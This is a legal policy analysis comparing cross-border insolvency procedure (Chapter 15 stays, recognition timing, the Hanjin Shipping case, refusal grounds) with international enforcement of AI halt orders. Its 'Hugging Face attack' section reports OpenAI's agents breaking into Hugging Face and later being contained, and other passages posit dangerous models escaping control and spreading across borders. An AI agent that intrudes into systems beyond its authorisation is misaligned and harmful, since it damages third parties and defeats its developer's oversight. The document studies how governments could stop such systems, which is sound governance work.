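An insolvency stay can keep an AI system running by stopping creditors from seizing its hardware. Suppose an AI developer from country A becomes insolvent while training a model in Virginia on chips it owns. A lender with a judgment against it is about to seize the chips. If an American court recognizes the developer's insolvency case, the lender has to stop, and the training run continues.

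The stay also forbids acts more readily than it requires them. The Justice Department (2020) argued before the Supreme Court that the automatic stay does not compel a creditor to return property it seized before the bankruptcy. The Court read the relevant clause the same way in 2021, in a case about cars that Chicago had impounded. A halt order, however, mostly requires acts, such as stopping the system and preserving its weights.

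Insolvency law does place some limits on the company, chiefly the bar on disposing of its assets in Article 20(1)(c) of the Model Law. The United States applies this bar through section 363, which requires court approval for transactions outside the ordinary course of business, and section 549, which lets a court undo unauthorized transfers. Neither would normally stop a training run, because the money and electricity it uses are ordinary expenses for an AI company and the run disposes of no other assets.

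These rules could do more about a transfer of model weights. Selling a model to another company is plainly a disposal, and an exclusive licence probably is too. But if the developer copies the weights to its own server in another country, ownership hasn't changed, so a judge might find no transfer to prohibit. It is also unclear where weights are "located" for the purposes of section 1520 when copies exist in several countries. Section 549 applies only after a transfer, when a court can order a buyer to return physical goods but can't be sure that a buyer has deleted every copy of a file. Adler adds that it is unsettled whether this power runs, in Chapter 15, from the opening of the foreign case or only from the American petition.

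The foreign representative's power to run the debtor's American business is closer to a halt order than the stay is. A representative with the passwords and authority over the staff could shut down a training run the same day. Under section 1522, the court can also attach conditions to the operation of the business, and could in principle require supervision of a dangerous system.

But the representative's duty is to preserve value for creditors. A half-trained model may be worth very little, while a finished one could be the developer's most valuable asset, so the representative has a good reason to let the run finish. The representative might stop it because the electricity costs too much or because regulators threaten heavy penalties. Insolvency law gives the representative no reason to close a profitable operation just because it endangers the public. The representative's powers would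 suit an official who enforces a halt, but that official would need a different duty.

Running a business through Chapter 15 also has practical limits. Adler notes that Chapter 15 omits several rules that apply to companies in Chapter 11, including one that limits a utility's right to cut off a bankrupt customer. A power company might therefore be free to disconnect the developer in Virginia. That would stop the training run, but only because the developer lacked a protection it would have had in Chapter 11.

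### Why bankruptcy would not cancel a halt order

Under American law, a developer generally could not use the stay to block a government halt order by filing for bankruptcy. Section 362(b)(4) exempts from the stay actions by a governmental unit to enforce its "police and regulatory power", which covers public health and safety as well as policing. The exemption includes taking control of property, so it could extend to seizing servers.

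Congress put the exemption in roughly its present form in 1998, in legislation connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before that, an agency that seized hazardous goods from a bankrupt company without the court's permission risked sanctions for violating the stay. The exemption now also covers organizations that exercise authority under the convention, so a bankrupt chemical company cannot use the stay to keep international inspectors out. This may be the most useful detail for AI governance, because it shows that Congress has already exempted a foreign-based treaty body from the stay on safety grounds.

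The purpose of the government's action matters. According to a legislative statement printed with the U.S. Code, Congress intended a narrow exemption for protecting public health and safety, one that would not cover a government protecting its financial interest in the debtor's property. The Justice Department's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* calls this the "pecuniary purpose test". A halt order issued because a model had escaped its developer's control should pass easily. An order to stop a developer from selling computing time that a government agency had already paid for probably would not. Cases in which a government cited safety but also wanted to help a domestic competitor would be harder.

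The exemption also applies only when the government itself acts. In *In re Soundview Elite Ltd* (2014), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, private parties had petitioned a Cayman Islands court to put Soundview into insolvency, with the support of the Cayman financial regulator. The American judge held that this support did not bring the petition within the exemption. Later steps in the Cayman court, including the appointment of liquidators, were void under American law, although the judge agreed to ratify some of them. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that cut off a bankrupt developer merely because officials had encouraged it might breach the stay, so a formal order to the company would be safer.

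Sections 1519(d) and 1521(d) of Chapter 15 prohibit a court from enjoining a police or regulatory act, before or after recognition. A developer whose insolvency began abroad therefore couldn't use section 1519 or 1521 to suspend an American halt order. These limits apply only to relief under those two sections, however, and a bankruptcy judge has a separate general power to issue necessary orders. A developer's lawyers would surely try to use that power, but they would have to explain why a judge should override the safety decision of a regulator that Congress had exempted.

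The exemption does not extend to collecting fines, because it only lets the government enforce a judgment "other than a money judgment". Suppose a developer defies a halt order for ten days before filing for bankruptcy, and the maximum fine under the House bill is $20 million a day. The department could continue the case and establish that the developer owes $200 million, but it could not seize the developer's bank accounts to collect the money. It would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy alongside the other creditors. The threat of further fines might then do little to deter managers who expect the company to fail anyway.

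The bill offers a second remedy. The Secretary could refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who could sue for "appropriate relief". An injunction requiring the developer to shut the system down is not a money judgment, so the government could enforce it despite the bankruptcy. A developer could much more easily escape a halt regime that relied only on fines.

American bankruptcy law counts foreign governments as governmental units, so a foreign regulator can also claim the exemption. But the exemption only removes the stay as an obstacle and does not give a foreign order force in the United States. If Ottawa ordered a bankrupt company to stop a model in Virginia, Canadian officials would still need an American authority to act on the order. Section 362(b)(4) also does not govern insolvencies in other countries, where local exceptions apply.

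### The stay and the halt order compared

The table uses the Chapter 15 stay, and takes its details of halt orders from the House bill and the advice to California.

| | Automatic stay under Chapter 15 | AI halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Everyone without an exemption, though American courts can punish only those they can reach | The company that the order names |
| What must stop | Lawsuits, seizures and debt collection against the debtor in the United States, and unauthorized transfers of its property there | The AI system or some of its functions, and training if the order covers it |
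| Trigger | A court's recognition of a foreign main proceeding | An official's finding that an incident has occurred (House bill) or that a catastrophe is imminent (California) |
| Duration | Until the case ends or the court lifts the stay; a creditor's request about property can end it for that creditor after 30 days | No end date in the House bill; until the danger has passed in the Californian proposal |
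| Penalty | The act is generally void; contempt, and damages for injured individuals | Up to $20 million a day under the House bill, or a court injunction |
| Who wants it | The debtor, its representative and creditors who would lose a race for the assets | The government that issues it, usually against the developer's wishes |

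## How quickly is recognition granted in practice?

An American court can protect a foreign debtor's property within days if the foreign representative asks for interim relief. Recognition itself took about five weeks in a typical early Chapter 15 case, and it can take months if a creditor opposes it.

### Why recognition normally takes at least three weeks

Rule 2002(q) of the federal bankruptcy rules requires 21 days' notice by mail of the recognition hearing. According to Adler, the notice goes to the debtor, to others administering its assets abroad, to its opponents in American lawsuits and to anyone the requested interim relief would restrain. The court can allow more time if creditors have foreign addresses.

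Objectors have less time than that, because Rule 1012 in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure* makes a response due at least seven days before the hearing, unless the court sets a different time. The rule in CustomsMobile's *Petition in a Chapter 15 Case* sets the same deadline for challenging the debtor's stated COMI. If the seafood administrator files on Monday 2 March and the court mails the notices that day, the hearing can take place on 23 March at the earliest. For a hearing on that date, the packaging supplier would have to respond by 16 March, which gives it two weeks to hire a lawyer, read the papers from country A and decide whether to object.

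The notice period mainly helps people who may not know about the foreign case. A developer that has received a halt order already knows about it, but the cloud companies that host its model and the businesses that rely on it would be in much the same position as the packaging supplier. If the receiving state waited three weeks for them to respond, it could not act in an emergency.

Since 1 December 2016, judges have been able to shorten the 21-day notice period if they hear the recognition petition together with a request for interim relief. Caplin & Drysdale's *Chapter 15 at 11* (2017) links this change to section 1517, which already required courts to decide at the earliest possible time. The paper was written a month after the amendment and leaves open whether shorter notice would become normal practice.

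### Measured times to recognition

Jang, Tak and Wang (2025), in *Global Insolvency and Cross-border Capital Flows*, compiled 549 Chapter 15 filings by companies from 59 countries between 2005 and 2020. Their timing figures come from the court dockets of only 66 cases, about half of the 130 filed nationwide between 2005 and 2009. These cases were filed in Delaware and the Southern District of New York, the two courts that handle most large corporate bankruptcies. In the 63 cases that had a recognition date, the median time from petition to recognition was 37 days and the mean was 49.

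The median is 16 days longer than the minimum notice period. Crowded court calendars and delays in sending notices may explain some of the difference. The mean is even higher because some cases took far longer than the rest.

In the study, the objection rate for Chapter 15 cases rounds to zero, compared with 5 percent for foreign companies in Chapter 11. The median Chapter 15 docket had about 37 entries, compared with 494 for Chapter 11. Although the study does not separate contested petitions from uncontested ones, the 37 days are therefore probably close to the time an unopposed petition takes.

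These figures are dated. The latest case in the timing sample is from 2009, when Chapter 15 was four years old and the 2016 amendment that let judges shorten the notice period had not yet passed. The sample also excludes courts with less experience of large bankruptcies, where foreign representatives might have waited longer.

Jang and colleagues also report a median of 26 days, and a mean of 31, until the court granted its first relief. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of emergency protection because the study's text counts from the Chapter 15 filing, while its appendix counts from the motion asking for relief. The median is also longer than the notice period that interim relief is supposed to cover. Many of the foreign representatives may have faced no immediate seizure and asked for nothing urgent. But the study's timeline shows the first relief as the point when the court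 grants the stay. If that is right, half of the companies went 26 days or more without protection.

There is less systematic evidence on contested recognition. The Avánzit petition dates from November 2007 and Judge Bernstein ruled on it in 2008, though the agreed injunction limited the harm from the delay. A representative without such an injunction who wins only on appeal can be worse off, because after *Black Gold* the stay is not backdated.

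An AI halt order would probably meet more opposition than a typical insolvency petition, because a developer has far more to lose than a creditor whom a stay only delays. If a halt takes effect only after full recognition, contested cases are therefore a better guide to how long it would take, although most published experience comes from unopposed cases.

### How interim relief fills the gap

Representatives typically ask for interim relief as soon as they file the petition. Adler warns that the judge has little information about the case at that point. How quickly representatives get relief depends partly on what they ask for.

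The representative can ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-lived injunction that a judge can issue on the day of the request and, if the case is urgent enough, before the other side has appeared. Under the federal civil rules, an order issued without notice expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to an extension. On its own it cannot cover a 21-day notice period, so the representative normally has to return for a preliminary injunction, which follows a hearing with both sides present.

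The other possibility is to ask the judge to apply the automatic stay provisionally. Caplin & Drysdale explain that this can be easier than seeking an injunction, because some courts require the representative to start an adversary proceeding for that, a separate lawsuit inside the bankruptcy with its own complaint, filing fee and summons. Courts disagree about whether interim relief under Chapter 15 needs one. In *Ace Track* (2016), an Illinois bankruptcy judge observed that requiring one would make interim relief "difficult if not impossible to obtain" before the recognition hearing.

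An injunction issued in a lawsuit also binds fewer people than the automatic stay. It binds only the parties and their representatives who receive actual notice of it, while the stay applies to everyone. This difference would matter a great deal for an AI halt. Suppose a government learns that copies of a dangerous model are running on rented servers in another country but doesn't yet know who owns the servers. It could not name the owners in a lawsuit, but an order that applied to anyone hosting the model would cover them from the start. Officials would still have to find the owners before they could enforce the order.

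### Hanjin's ships in September 2016

The collapse of Hanjin Shipping shows how these procedures work when the debtor's property is moving between countries. Hanjin was South Korea's largest shipping company and carried more than 100 million tons of cargo a year. When it failed, it was renting most of its ships heading for the United States.

Companies that supply a ship with fuel or tugs often acquire a maritime lien, a claim against the ship itself. American law creates such liens automatically in many situations, even if the supplier's contract was not with the shipowner. To enforce a lien, the supplier asks a court to arrest the ship, which means holding it in port. A court can arrest a ship only in its own waters, but Hanjin's creditors were waiting in ports around the world, so its ships could avoid arrest only by staying at sea with their customers' cargo.

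The first arrest came before Hanjin's insolvency. Marine Link's *Gloomy Fate of Hanjin Rome* (2016) reports that a Singapore court arrested the container ship Hanjin Rome on 29 August 2016, after the German shipowner Rickmers claimed money from Hanjin. Seatrade Maritime News' *Hanjin Rome arrest Singapore stands despite local court stay order* dates the arrest to 30 August.

On Wednesday 31 August, Hanjin applied to the Seoul Central District Court for rehabilitation, the Korean form of reorganization. The court barred creditors from enforcing their claims that same day, and it meant the order to apply worldwide.

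On **Thursday 1 September**, the Seoul court opened the rehabilitation case, put Hanjin's chief executive in charge and asked for a revival plan by 25 November, according to *Hanjin fall out need rapid reaction* by Quadrant Chambers, a London barristers' chambers. The chambers understood that creditors had already had ships arrested in Singapore and at Chinese ports, including Tianjin and Shanghai.

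On Friday 2 September, Hanjin's representative petitioned for recognition in Newark, New Jersey, and filed an emergency motion for interim relief. The hearing took place on Tuesday because Monday was the Labor Day holiday.

On Tuesday 6 September, thirteen loaded Hanjin ships were waiting outside American waters. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey's *Decision and Order with Respect to Motion of Maritime Lienholders for Reconsideration* (2016) records that a group of fuel suppliers and tug companies told Judge John Sherwood that a stay would deprive them of their liens, and asked that Hanjin post a bond or other security first. Because they had raised this for the first time at the hearing, Sherwood made a temporary compromise that let the ships enter port without risk of arrest but barred them from leaving the country until he had decided the question.

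Hanjin's lawyers also said around this time that the United Kingdom and Japan had already recognized the Korean case, according to Seward & Kissel, a law firm that followed the American hearing. White & Case's *Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd* confirms the English recognition. If so, both courts acted within six days of the Korean filing, although under Japanese law the court decides separately whether to grant any relief.

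On Friday 9 September, Sherwood learned that none of the ships had come in under his compromise and that one bound for the West Coast had turned around. Cargo owners, including Samsung Electronics and Ashley Furniture, were worried about goods stuck at sea and in ports. Terminal and warehouse operators were running out of space. Hanjin had found enough money to dock and unload only four ships, so it could hardly post security for all thirteen. Sherwood lifted the ban on ships leaving and told the suppliers to file their claims in Korea.

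The High Court of Singapore acted on the same day, according to Mondaq's *Hanjin Shipping current jurisdictional status and options Singapore*. It heard only Hanjin's side and granted interim orders that stopped lawsuits and arrests until a full hearing. Singapore didn't adopt the Model Law until 2017, so the court had to rely on its inherent powers. The heading of the court's judgment, *In the matter of Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd* (2016), cites only a general statute on the courts and a procedural rule. Seatrade Maritime News dates the order to 14 September, so it came between nine and 14 days after the Korean filing.

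By **Monday 12 September**, a Hanjin ship was unloading at a Californian port, according to a press report that Caplin & Drysdale cite. That was 12 days after the Seoul court's order and three days after the wider American order.

The suppliers asked Sherwood to reconsider. They argued that Korean law lets a creditor arrest a ship only if its claim is against the ship's owner, and that Hanjin owned few of these ships, so they would lose their chance to collect once the ships left the United States. Sherwood heard them on Thursday 15 September and refused on Tuesday 20 September. Three creditors had appealed, but the district court would not suspend the order during the appeal, and the federal appeals court dismissed their challenge to that refusal.

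Sherwood admitted that he did not fully understand how Korea would treat maritime liens. He was willing to assume that the suppliers had better rights in the United States, but he thought the harm to everyone else outweighed their loss. The order was interim, but in practice it may have settled the matter permanently, because a ship that had unloaded and sailed could no longer be arrested in the United States. Interim relief against an AI system could have equally lasting effects, for example on a hospital that has to change its software within a day.

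Sherwood's first compromise failed even though it nominally offered Hanjin the protection from arrest it had asked for. A ship that could not leave would have been trapped almost as effectively as an arrested one, and Hanjin's creditors might still have won the right to seize it. Hanjin would not start a voyage until it was sure the ship could complete it. A cloud provider might react the same way if an interim order required it to shut down a customer's model but left open whether the customer could later sue it for breach of contract.

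### What the orders saved and what they missed

The American order came in time for ships that were still at sea. On 9 September, Bloomberg's *Hanjin Wins U.S. Bankruptcy Shield, Allowing Cargo Off Ships* (2016) reported that at least four vessels could now unload without risk of seizure. Sherwood's stay covered the ships Hanjin owned and also those it chartered, for as long as the charter lasted. He reasoned that a claim against a chartered ship rested partly on Hanjin's own debts and that arresting the ship would interfere with Hanjin's right to use it.

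The orders did not release ships that creditors had already arrested. For example, creditors had arrested the Hanjin Montevideo in California before the petition of 2 September. Sherwood left it outside the stay because those creditors already had enforceable claims when the matter came before him. The other suppliers had liens that would become enforceable only if a ship entered American waters, and by then the Korean stay was in force. A court had also issued an arrest writ for the Seaspan Efficiency, but Sherwood did not specifically address that ship.

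Singapore made the same exception. Its stay did not free the Hanjin Rome because the ship was arrested before Hanjin applied for the stay. The ship came into port to unload on 3 October and stayed in the court's custody. Seatrade Maritime News' *Hanjin Rome sold Singapore courts* lists it as sold on 1 March 2017. The ship, the last container ship in Hanjin's fleet, left the next day for a scrapyard in Chittagong.

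Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global shipping*, a briefing from shortly after the American order, reported five arrested vessels and 59 waiting in the open sea. Ships were waiting partly for fear of arrest, but also because ports and the Suez Canal had turned ships away and many port operators wanted to know who would pay for docking and unloading. A stay could not make terminals work without payment. Hanjin still needed cash for each ship, so Sherwood's order immediately helped only four of the thirteen.

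In insolvency law, the harm from missing a deadline can be large, but it is usually financial. The Hanjin Rome's arrest, for example, gave one group of creditors an advantage over the rest. But if a copy of a dangerous AI model leaves a country before the receiving court acts, an order there cannot bring it back. AI halt orders also should not copy the insolvency rule that protects completed seizures. They should bind someone who obtained the model's weights before recognition as firmly as someone who tries to obtain them later.

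The treatment of chartered ships applies better to AI halts. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company is in the same position as Hanjin, which chartered ships from their owners, and Sherwood showed that a court can extend an interim order to property the debtor only uses. But his order benefited the shipowners by keeping creditors from seizing their ships. A cloud company would lose revenue during a halt, so it would have more reason to contest the order.

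### Forty-three applications

Hanjin had to apply separately in each country. Seatrade Maritime News reported that it was seeking stay orders in 43 countries, while Clifford Chance's *Hanjin collapse washes up on Australian shores* (2016) says more than 30. The Korean stay took effect at home within a day. Protection in the United States took six days and came only on Sherwood's restrictive terms. Most of the delay arose because each foreign court had to receive a petition, schedule a hearing and hear whoever appeared.

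Formal recognition came much later. CNSS's *Hanjin Shipping* (2017), a bulletin for the shipping industry, reports that the New Jersey court had set the hearing for 22 November. Chiem (2016), in *Bankrupt Hanjin Lands Ch. 15 Recognition In NJ*, reports that the judge recognized the Korean case on 13 December and confirmed his earlier order against seizures. That was 102 days after the petition, almost three times the median in Jang and colleagues' sample. The delay probably did Hanjin little harm, because the interim order had already applied the automatic stay. A court that has granted interim relief has less reason to rule quickly on recognition.

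### The Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press accounts, the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that they probably were and moved to contain them.

The table shows when each kind of protection would have taken effect if a government had issued a halt order and asked another country's court for help on the first day of the attack, or on the day OpenAI traced it. It assumes the court acted as quickly as courts have in insolvency cases.

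| Protection | Time from the request | Request on 11 July | Request on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interim order, as in Hanjin's American case | 4 days | 15 July | 24 July |
| Earliest recognition hearing with ordinary notice | 21 days | 1 August | 10 August |
| Median recognition in the sample of Jang and colleagues | 37 days | 17 August | 26 August |
| Formal recognition, as in Hanjin's American case | 102 days | 21 October | 30 October |

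None of these would have stopped the attack. Even if a government had known on 11 July what was happening, the interim order would have come two days after the attack ended. That day was a Saturday, and Hanjin's petition also had to wait over a weekend. In practice, no authority could have addressed an order to OpenAI before 20 July, because OpenAI itself had not traced the attack to its agents until then.

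Interim relief is the only one of these protections that could have mattered, and only after 20 July. If some of the agents had still been running on servers abroad, an order on 24 July could have required the servers' owners to shut them down and keep their logs for investigators. Under the regular notice period, the agents could have kept running for another three weeks. But OpenAI was willing to contain its own agents, so it is unclear whether a foreign court order would have helped. An order would matter more if the developer refused to act or had lost access to the servers.

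For an incident like this one, slow detection matters more than slow courts. Seven days passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, longer than Hanjin's first American order took. Slow reporting could add to the delay, because officials cannot ask another state for help until they know about the incident. Under the House bill's 15-day limit, a report on an attack traced on 20 July would be due by 4 August, 11 days after a court working at Hanjin's speed could have acted. California's proposed 48-hour limit would have expired on 22 July.

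Faster courts would matter in a different kind of emergency, where the authorities know which system is responsible while it is still spreading. An AI model can be copied across a border in hours, so even the four days of the Hanjin case would be too slow. American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order on the day of a request. Preparing requests for dozens of countries at once is harder, because each has its own court, lawyers and standard of proof, and some have no relevant statute, as was the case in Singapore in 2016.

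## When do courts refuse recognition?

A government that had prepared its requests in advance would still need foreign courts to grant them. In insolvency cases, courts nearly always do. When they refuse, it is usually because the debtor has too little connection with the country where its case is pending. Refusals on public policy grounds are very rare. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has by far the most published cases.

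### Refusal rates

In *An Empirical Look at Chapter 15*, Westbrook examined the court files of all 375 Chapter 15 cases filed up to 18 February 2010. Of the 253 with a clear result, 237 ended in recognition, four in recognition as a non-main proceeding only, and 12 in refusal, a refusal rate of just under 5 percent.

The rate leaves out cases that ended or stalled before a ruling. Foreign representatives withdrew 35 petitions, three more ended in dismissals of unclear origin, and in four the court granted only provisional relief. If all 42 count as defeats, along with the four non-main cases, the failure rate rises to about 19 percent. Westbrook thinks most of the 42 settled or became unnecessary, since few representatives would file a petition and then drop it because they expected to lose. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives. Westbrook also had a stake in the subject, because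 he worked on the Model Law and was involved in Avánzit on the winning side.

Mevorach's *The UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (2011) looked at 195 company cases from eight countries up to the end of 2010. Courts granted recognition in 186 and did not in the other nine (about 5 percent). Three of the nine were hardly refusals, because the parties agreed to dismiss two of the petitions and the judge in the third case gave the representative 60 days to file properly. Of the 186 successful petitions, 27 (14 percent) met an obstacle such as an objection or an appeal, but courts rejected most of the objections.

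All nine failures were American, but so were three quarters of the cases. Mevorach found 26 cases in the United Kingdom, ten in Canada and no more than four in any other country, so the lack of refusals outside the United States is weak evidence that courts there refuse less often. The study also excluded individual debtors, so it leaves out a refusal in New Zealand. In *Williams v Simpson*, the English trustee obtained a search warrant, but the court later declined to recognize the English bankruptcy because the debtor's centre of main interests was in New Zealand and he had no establishment in England. The court still put the trustee in charge of the debtor's New Zealand assets, under an older provision on helping foreign courts.

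Later figures are similar. In Weinberg Crocco's study of relief, which drew on filings between 2005 and 2018, courts had recognized 128 of the 129 company cases, though the sample may under-represent petitions that failed early. Weinberg Crocco also cites Westbrook's later count of 591 filings, in which about 96 percent received some form of recognition and 92 percent received exactly what they had requested. No comparable count seems to exist for the years since 2018. In *Mind the Gap*, Bortner counts nearly 700 Chapter 15 filings by foreign companies between 2019 and 2024 but says only that courts nearly always grant recognition.

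These rates exclude petitions that lawyers decided not to file. Westbrook's data suggest that fewer petitions came from offshore havens after a well-known refusal in 2007, so the refusal rate is low partly because lawyers learned which cases would lose.

Courts can also recognize a case but grant less relief than the representative wants. In Weinberg Crocco's sample, they refused discretionary relief in under 5 percent of recognized cases but attached qualifications in 37.5 percent, mostly by lifting the stay for particular creditors. Leong (2011), in *Is Chapter 15 Universalist or Territorialist?*, reports that courts entrusted American assets to the foreign proceeding in only 45.5 percent of recognized cases. Weinberg Crocco gives Leong's figure as 9 percent and points out that many representatives never ask for the assets, so neither number measures judicial reluctance well.

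### Companies registered in one country and run from another

COMI seldom decides a case, though lawyers have written a great deal about it. Parties raised it in the pleadings of 80 of Westbrook's cases but seriously argued it in only 24 of those with a ruling, and the challenge clearly succeeded in 11. COMI still accounts for a large share of refusals because there are so few.

In the 2007 *Bear Stearns* case, liquidators from the Cayman Islands asked a New York court to recognize the insolvency of two hedge funds registered there. Nobody objected, but Judge Lifland refused. According to the petition, the funds' important operations were all in the United States and they did no significant business in the Cayman Islands. He ruled that their center of main interests (COMI) was in the United States, so the Cayman case was not a main proceeding. It was not a non-main proceeding either, because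 the funds had no establishment in the Cayman Islands, which the statute defines as a place of operations with "nontransitory economic activity". A higher court affirmed his decision.

*Bear Stearns* greatly weakened the presumption that a debtor's centre of main interests is at its registered office. The presumption still settles easy cases, but if the facts seem to place the centre elsewhere, a judge must examine them even when nobody objects. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Bankruptcy Court Denies Chapter 15 Recognition of Maltese Liquidation*, the relevant facts include where the headquarters, managers, main assets and creditors are, and which country's law would govern most disputes. Courts also ask where creditors would have expected the centre to be.

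A court can recognize one of a debtor's foreign proceedings and refuse another, as happened with British American, an insurer with customers across the Caribbean. When its representatives from the Bahamas asked a Florida court for recognition, the judge refused because the insurer had essentially no operations in the Bahamas. An affiliate in Trinidad carried out nearly all of the insurer's operations. The judge recognized a second proceeding, in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, as non-main because the insurer had staff, accounts and policyholders there, which was enough for an establishment.

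### Debtors that have moved

A company's centre of main interests (COMI) can change between the start of its insolvency and the American petition, which may come years later. In *Fairfield Sentry* (2013), about a British Virgin Islands fund that had invested mostly with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, the federal appeals court in New York held that courts should determine COMI as of the date of the Chapter 15 petition. It relied mainly on the present tense of section 1517. A judge may also look at the period between the start of the foreign case and the petition to check that the debtor has not manipulated its COMI in bad faith.

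Under this rule, a liquidator's work can help to establish a COMI, which can be lost if the liquidator does nothing. Geden Holdings was the Maltese parent of about 50 shipping companies. A court in Malta ordered its liquidation in June 2017, but the first liquidator received no documents and resigned, and he was not replaced until December 2023. His successor petitioned a Texas court in April 2025. A creditor objected that Malta was a "letterbox jurisdiction" and that Geden had done business in Turkey. Judge Alfredo Pérez accepted that Geden's COMI might have been in Malta in 2017. By 2025, though, the company had stopped trading, and the liquidator testified that he had not held a creditors' meeting or carried out his other general duties. In August 2025 Pérez refused to recognise the liquidation as either a main or a non-main proceeding. The liquidator has appealed.

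Pérez refused two more petitions in February 2026, both from liquidators in Hong Kong. One concerned Siegfried Lee, a businessman who had left Hong Kong in 2016 and lived in the United States since 2017. His bankruptcy dated from 2001, but by the time of the petition he had no home or business in Hong Kong. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused a Russian petition for the same reason. Potter and Jericho (2026) explain in *3 Chapter 15 Rulings in 4 Days* that the banker Alexander Zheleznyak had left Russia in 2016, three years before a court there declared him bankrupt in his absence, and now lived in a Boston suburb. He still owned property in Russia and held a licence to practise law there, but neither amounted to a current business.

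The other Hong Kong petition was for Lee's former company, Siu-Fung Ceramics. Pérez agreed that its COMI was in Hong Kong but refused recognition because it had no property in the United States on the day of the petition. A retainer paid to American lawyers often counts as such property, but Siu-Fung's liquidators paid theirs a little too late. Potter and Jericho, in *3 Strikes Against Chapter 15*, think an earlier payment would probably have secured recognition. An appeals court elsewhere in the country held in 2024 that Chapter 15 doesn't require local property at all.

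The four refusals in nine months reveal little about how a court would treat a fresh emergency, because the foreign cases behind them were between about seven and 24 years old when the petitions were filed. They do show a weakness in testing a debtor's center of main interests (COMI) at the petition date, because a debtor who moves for innocent reasons can defeat recognition as effectively as one who is running away. *Why Two Facets of Chapter 15 Rulings Hinder Cross-border Insolvency Petitions* argues for testing COMI at the start of the foreign case instead. UNCITRAL's revised guide to the Model Law also recommends that date.

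### Subsidiaries

Courts normally decide recognition separately for each company in a group. Black Press, a Canadian newspaper publisher, entered a Canadian reorganization in 2024 and asked a Delaware court to extend recognition to its three American subsidiaries, in Hawaii, Alaska and Washington. It argued that its head office in British Columbia directed them. The American agency that insures pensions objected. Judge Walrath refused recognition for the subsidiaries because they had their own publishers, sold their own advertising and could operate independently.

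Another Delaware judge had taken a different view in the 2012 Catalyst Paper case. He recognized the Canadian proceeding as main for eight American affiliates because "the shots that are called come out of Canada". Lennox, Ball and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Day, compare such cases and conclude that some courts are more receptive than others but all demand solid facts. Mevorach found that courts accepted a single country for all the members in 75 of 81 group cases, which suggests that groups usually succeed.

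A court can also refuse recognition for a subsidiary that the foreign court did not supervise. The music company Mood Media sought recognition for 14 American subsidiaries of its Canadian parent. The New York court found that the Canadian judge had neither controlled them nor given them directions. They only benefited from orders about the parent, so they were not debtors.

### The public policy exception

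Article 6 of the Model Law and section 1506 let a court refuse any action that would be "manifestly contrary" to its country's public policy. UNCITRAL's guide explains that "manifestly" is meant to restrict refusals to exceptional circumstances and matters of fundamental importance to the state. A difference between foreign and local law is not enough to justify refusal. American judges have mostly asked whether the foreign procedure was unfair, and whether assisting the foreign case would severely impair a constitutional or statutory right.

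In *Fairfield Sentry*, opponents complained that the court in the British Virgin Islands had sealed its files. The American appeals court upheld recognition, reasoning that public access to court records is important but qualified, since American courts seal documents too. Of the nine failures Mevorach identified, only *Gold & Honey* rested partly on public policy. The court there objected that the Israeli receivership had breached an American stay.

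*In re Toft* (2011) is the clearest case of a court refusing recognition. A German court had allowed the administrator of a surgeon's insolvency to intercept the surgeon's post and email, and an English court had already enforced that order. Without telling the surgeon, the administrator asked a New York bankruptcy court to recognize the German case and give him access to email held by two American internet companies. Judge Gropper refused because American privacy and wiretap statutes prohibit this kind of interception, and anyone who carried out the order could have faced prosecution. He said, however, that courts should apply the public policy exception sparingly, and later judges have repeated the remark.

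In the insolvency of the German chipmaker Qimonda, the dispute over Samsung's patent licences concerned only the relief available in the United States, and the German case kept its recognition. The bankruptcy judge weighed the interests on both sides and also held that cancelling the licences would undermine a fundamental American policy of promoting technological innovation. The appeals court upheld the result on the balance of interests, so the public policy ruling has less authority than it might seem.

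A Canadian case from May 2026 raised the question whether the exception applies to a business that violates federal law. The Cannabist Company's subsidiaries grow and sell cannabis in eight American states, which is legal under those states' laws but illegal under federal law. Its parent companies, which owed $180 million, had filed in Canada and sought recognition in Delaware. A bank that had lent to the subsidiaries objected that recognition would offend American public policy. The judge approved a negotiated order that recognized the case but let the bank pursue its objection later. Potter and Jericho infer that he didn't think the exception applied. But he issued no written opinion and the issue was not really contested, so the decision is weak support for any general rule.

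Recognition has also been challenged on constitutional grounds in Mexico. In a case about an individual's bankruptcy, the country's Supreme Court held in 2005 that recognition was not unconstitutional or inherently discriminatory against local creditors.

### Which state's halt order would count?

A regime for AI halt orders would need some test of connection, or any government could claim the power to halt any developer. Suppose a developer has its registered office in country B, its engineers and executives in California, and rented chips in Norway. If the test copied the presumption about registered offices, an order from country B would start with an advantage over an American one. But if the developer had nothing in country B except its registered office, it would have a strong argument against that order, as *Bear Stearns* shows. It could hardly make the same argument against an American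 order, because its engineers and executives are in California.

In an insolvency, creditors care where a company's managers and assets are, but for a halt order the court would probably most need to know who can stop the system and from where. This may be hard to establish when administrators in several countries hold the same access rights. If a judge had to investigate it on the first day, the procedure would lose most of its speed advantage.

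Companies in insolvency usually shift their COMI towards a court they like. Ocean Rig, a drilling company, moved from the Marshall Islands, where the law did not permit corporate restructuring, to the Cayman Islands, where it did, and an American court accepted the change. An AI developer would instead have an incentive to move away from a government that it expected to halt its model.

A bad-faith check like the one in *Fairfield Sentry* might catch a developer that moved its head office a week after the order, but it would be much less useful against one that had moved a year earlier and could point to lower taxes. Proving a motive also takes evidence that nobody will have in an emergency. A fixed look-back period would be simpler. Under the EU's insolvency regulation, a company that has moved its registered office to another member state within the previous three months loses the presumption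 in its favour. A developer that can see a dispute coming, however, could move more than three months ahead.

Corporate groups would probably cause more trouble than relocations. Under the approach in *Black Press*, an order against an American parent would not automatically reach the Irish subsidiary that held the weights, especially if the subsidiary could run the model without help. *Mood Media* suggests that the order should at least name each affiliate and specify what each must do. The Siu-Fung condition would also fit poorly, because officials may need a court's help to find out whether a copy of the model is in the country, and they could not get that help if they first had to prove the copy was there.

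### Speech, property and due process

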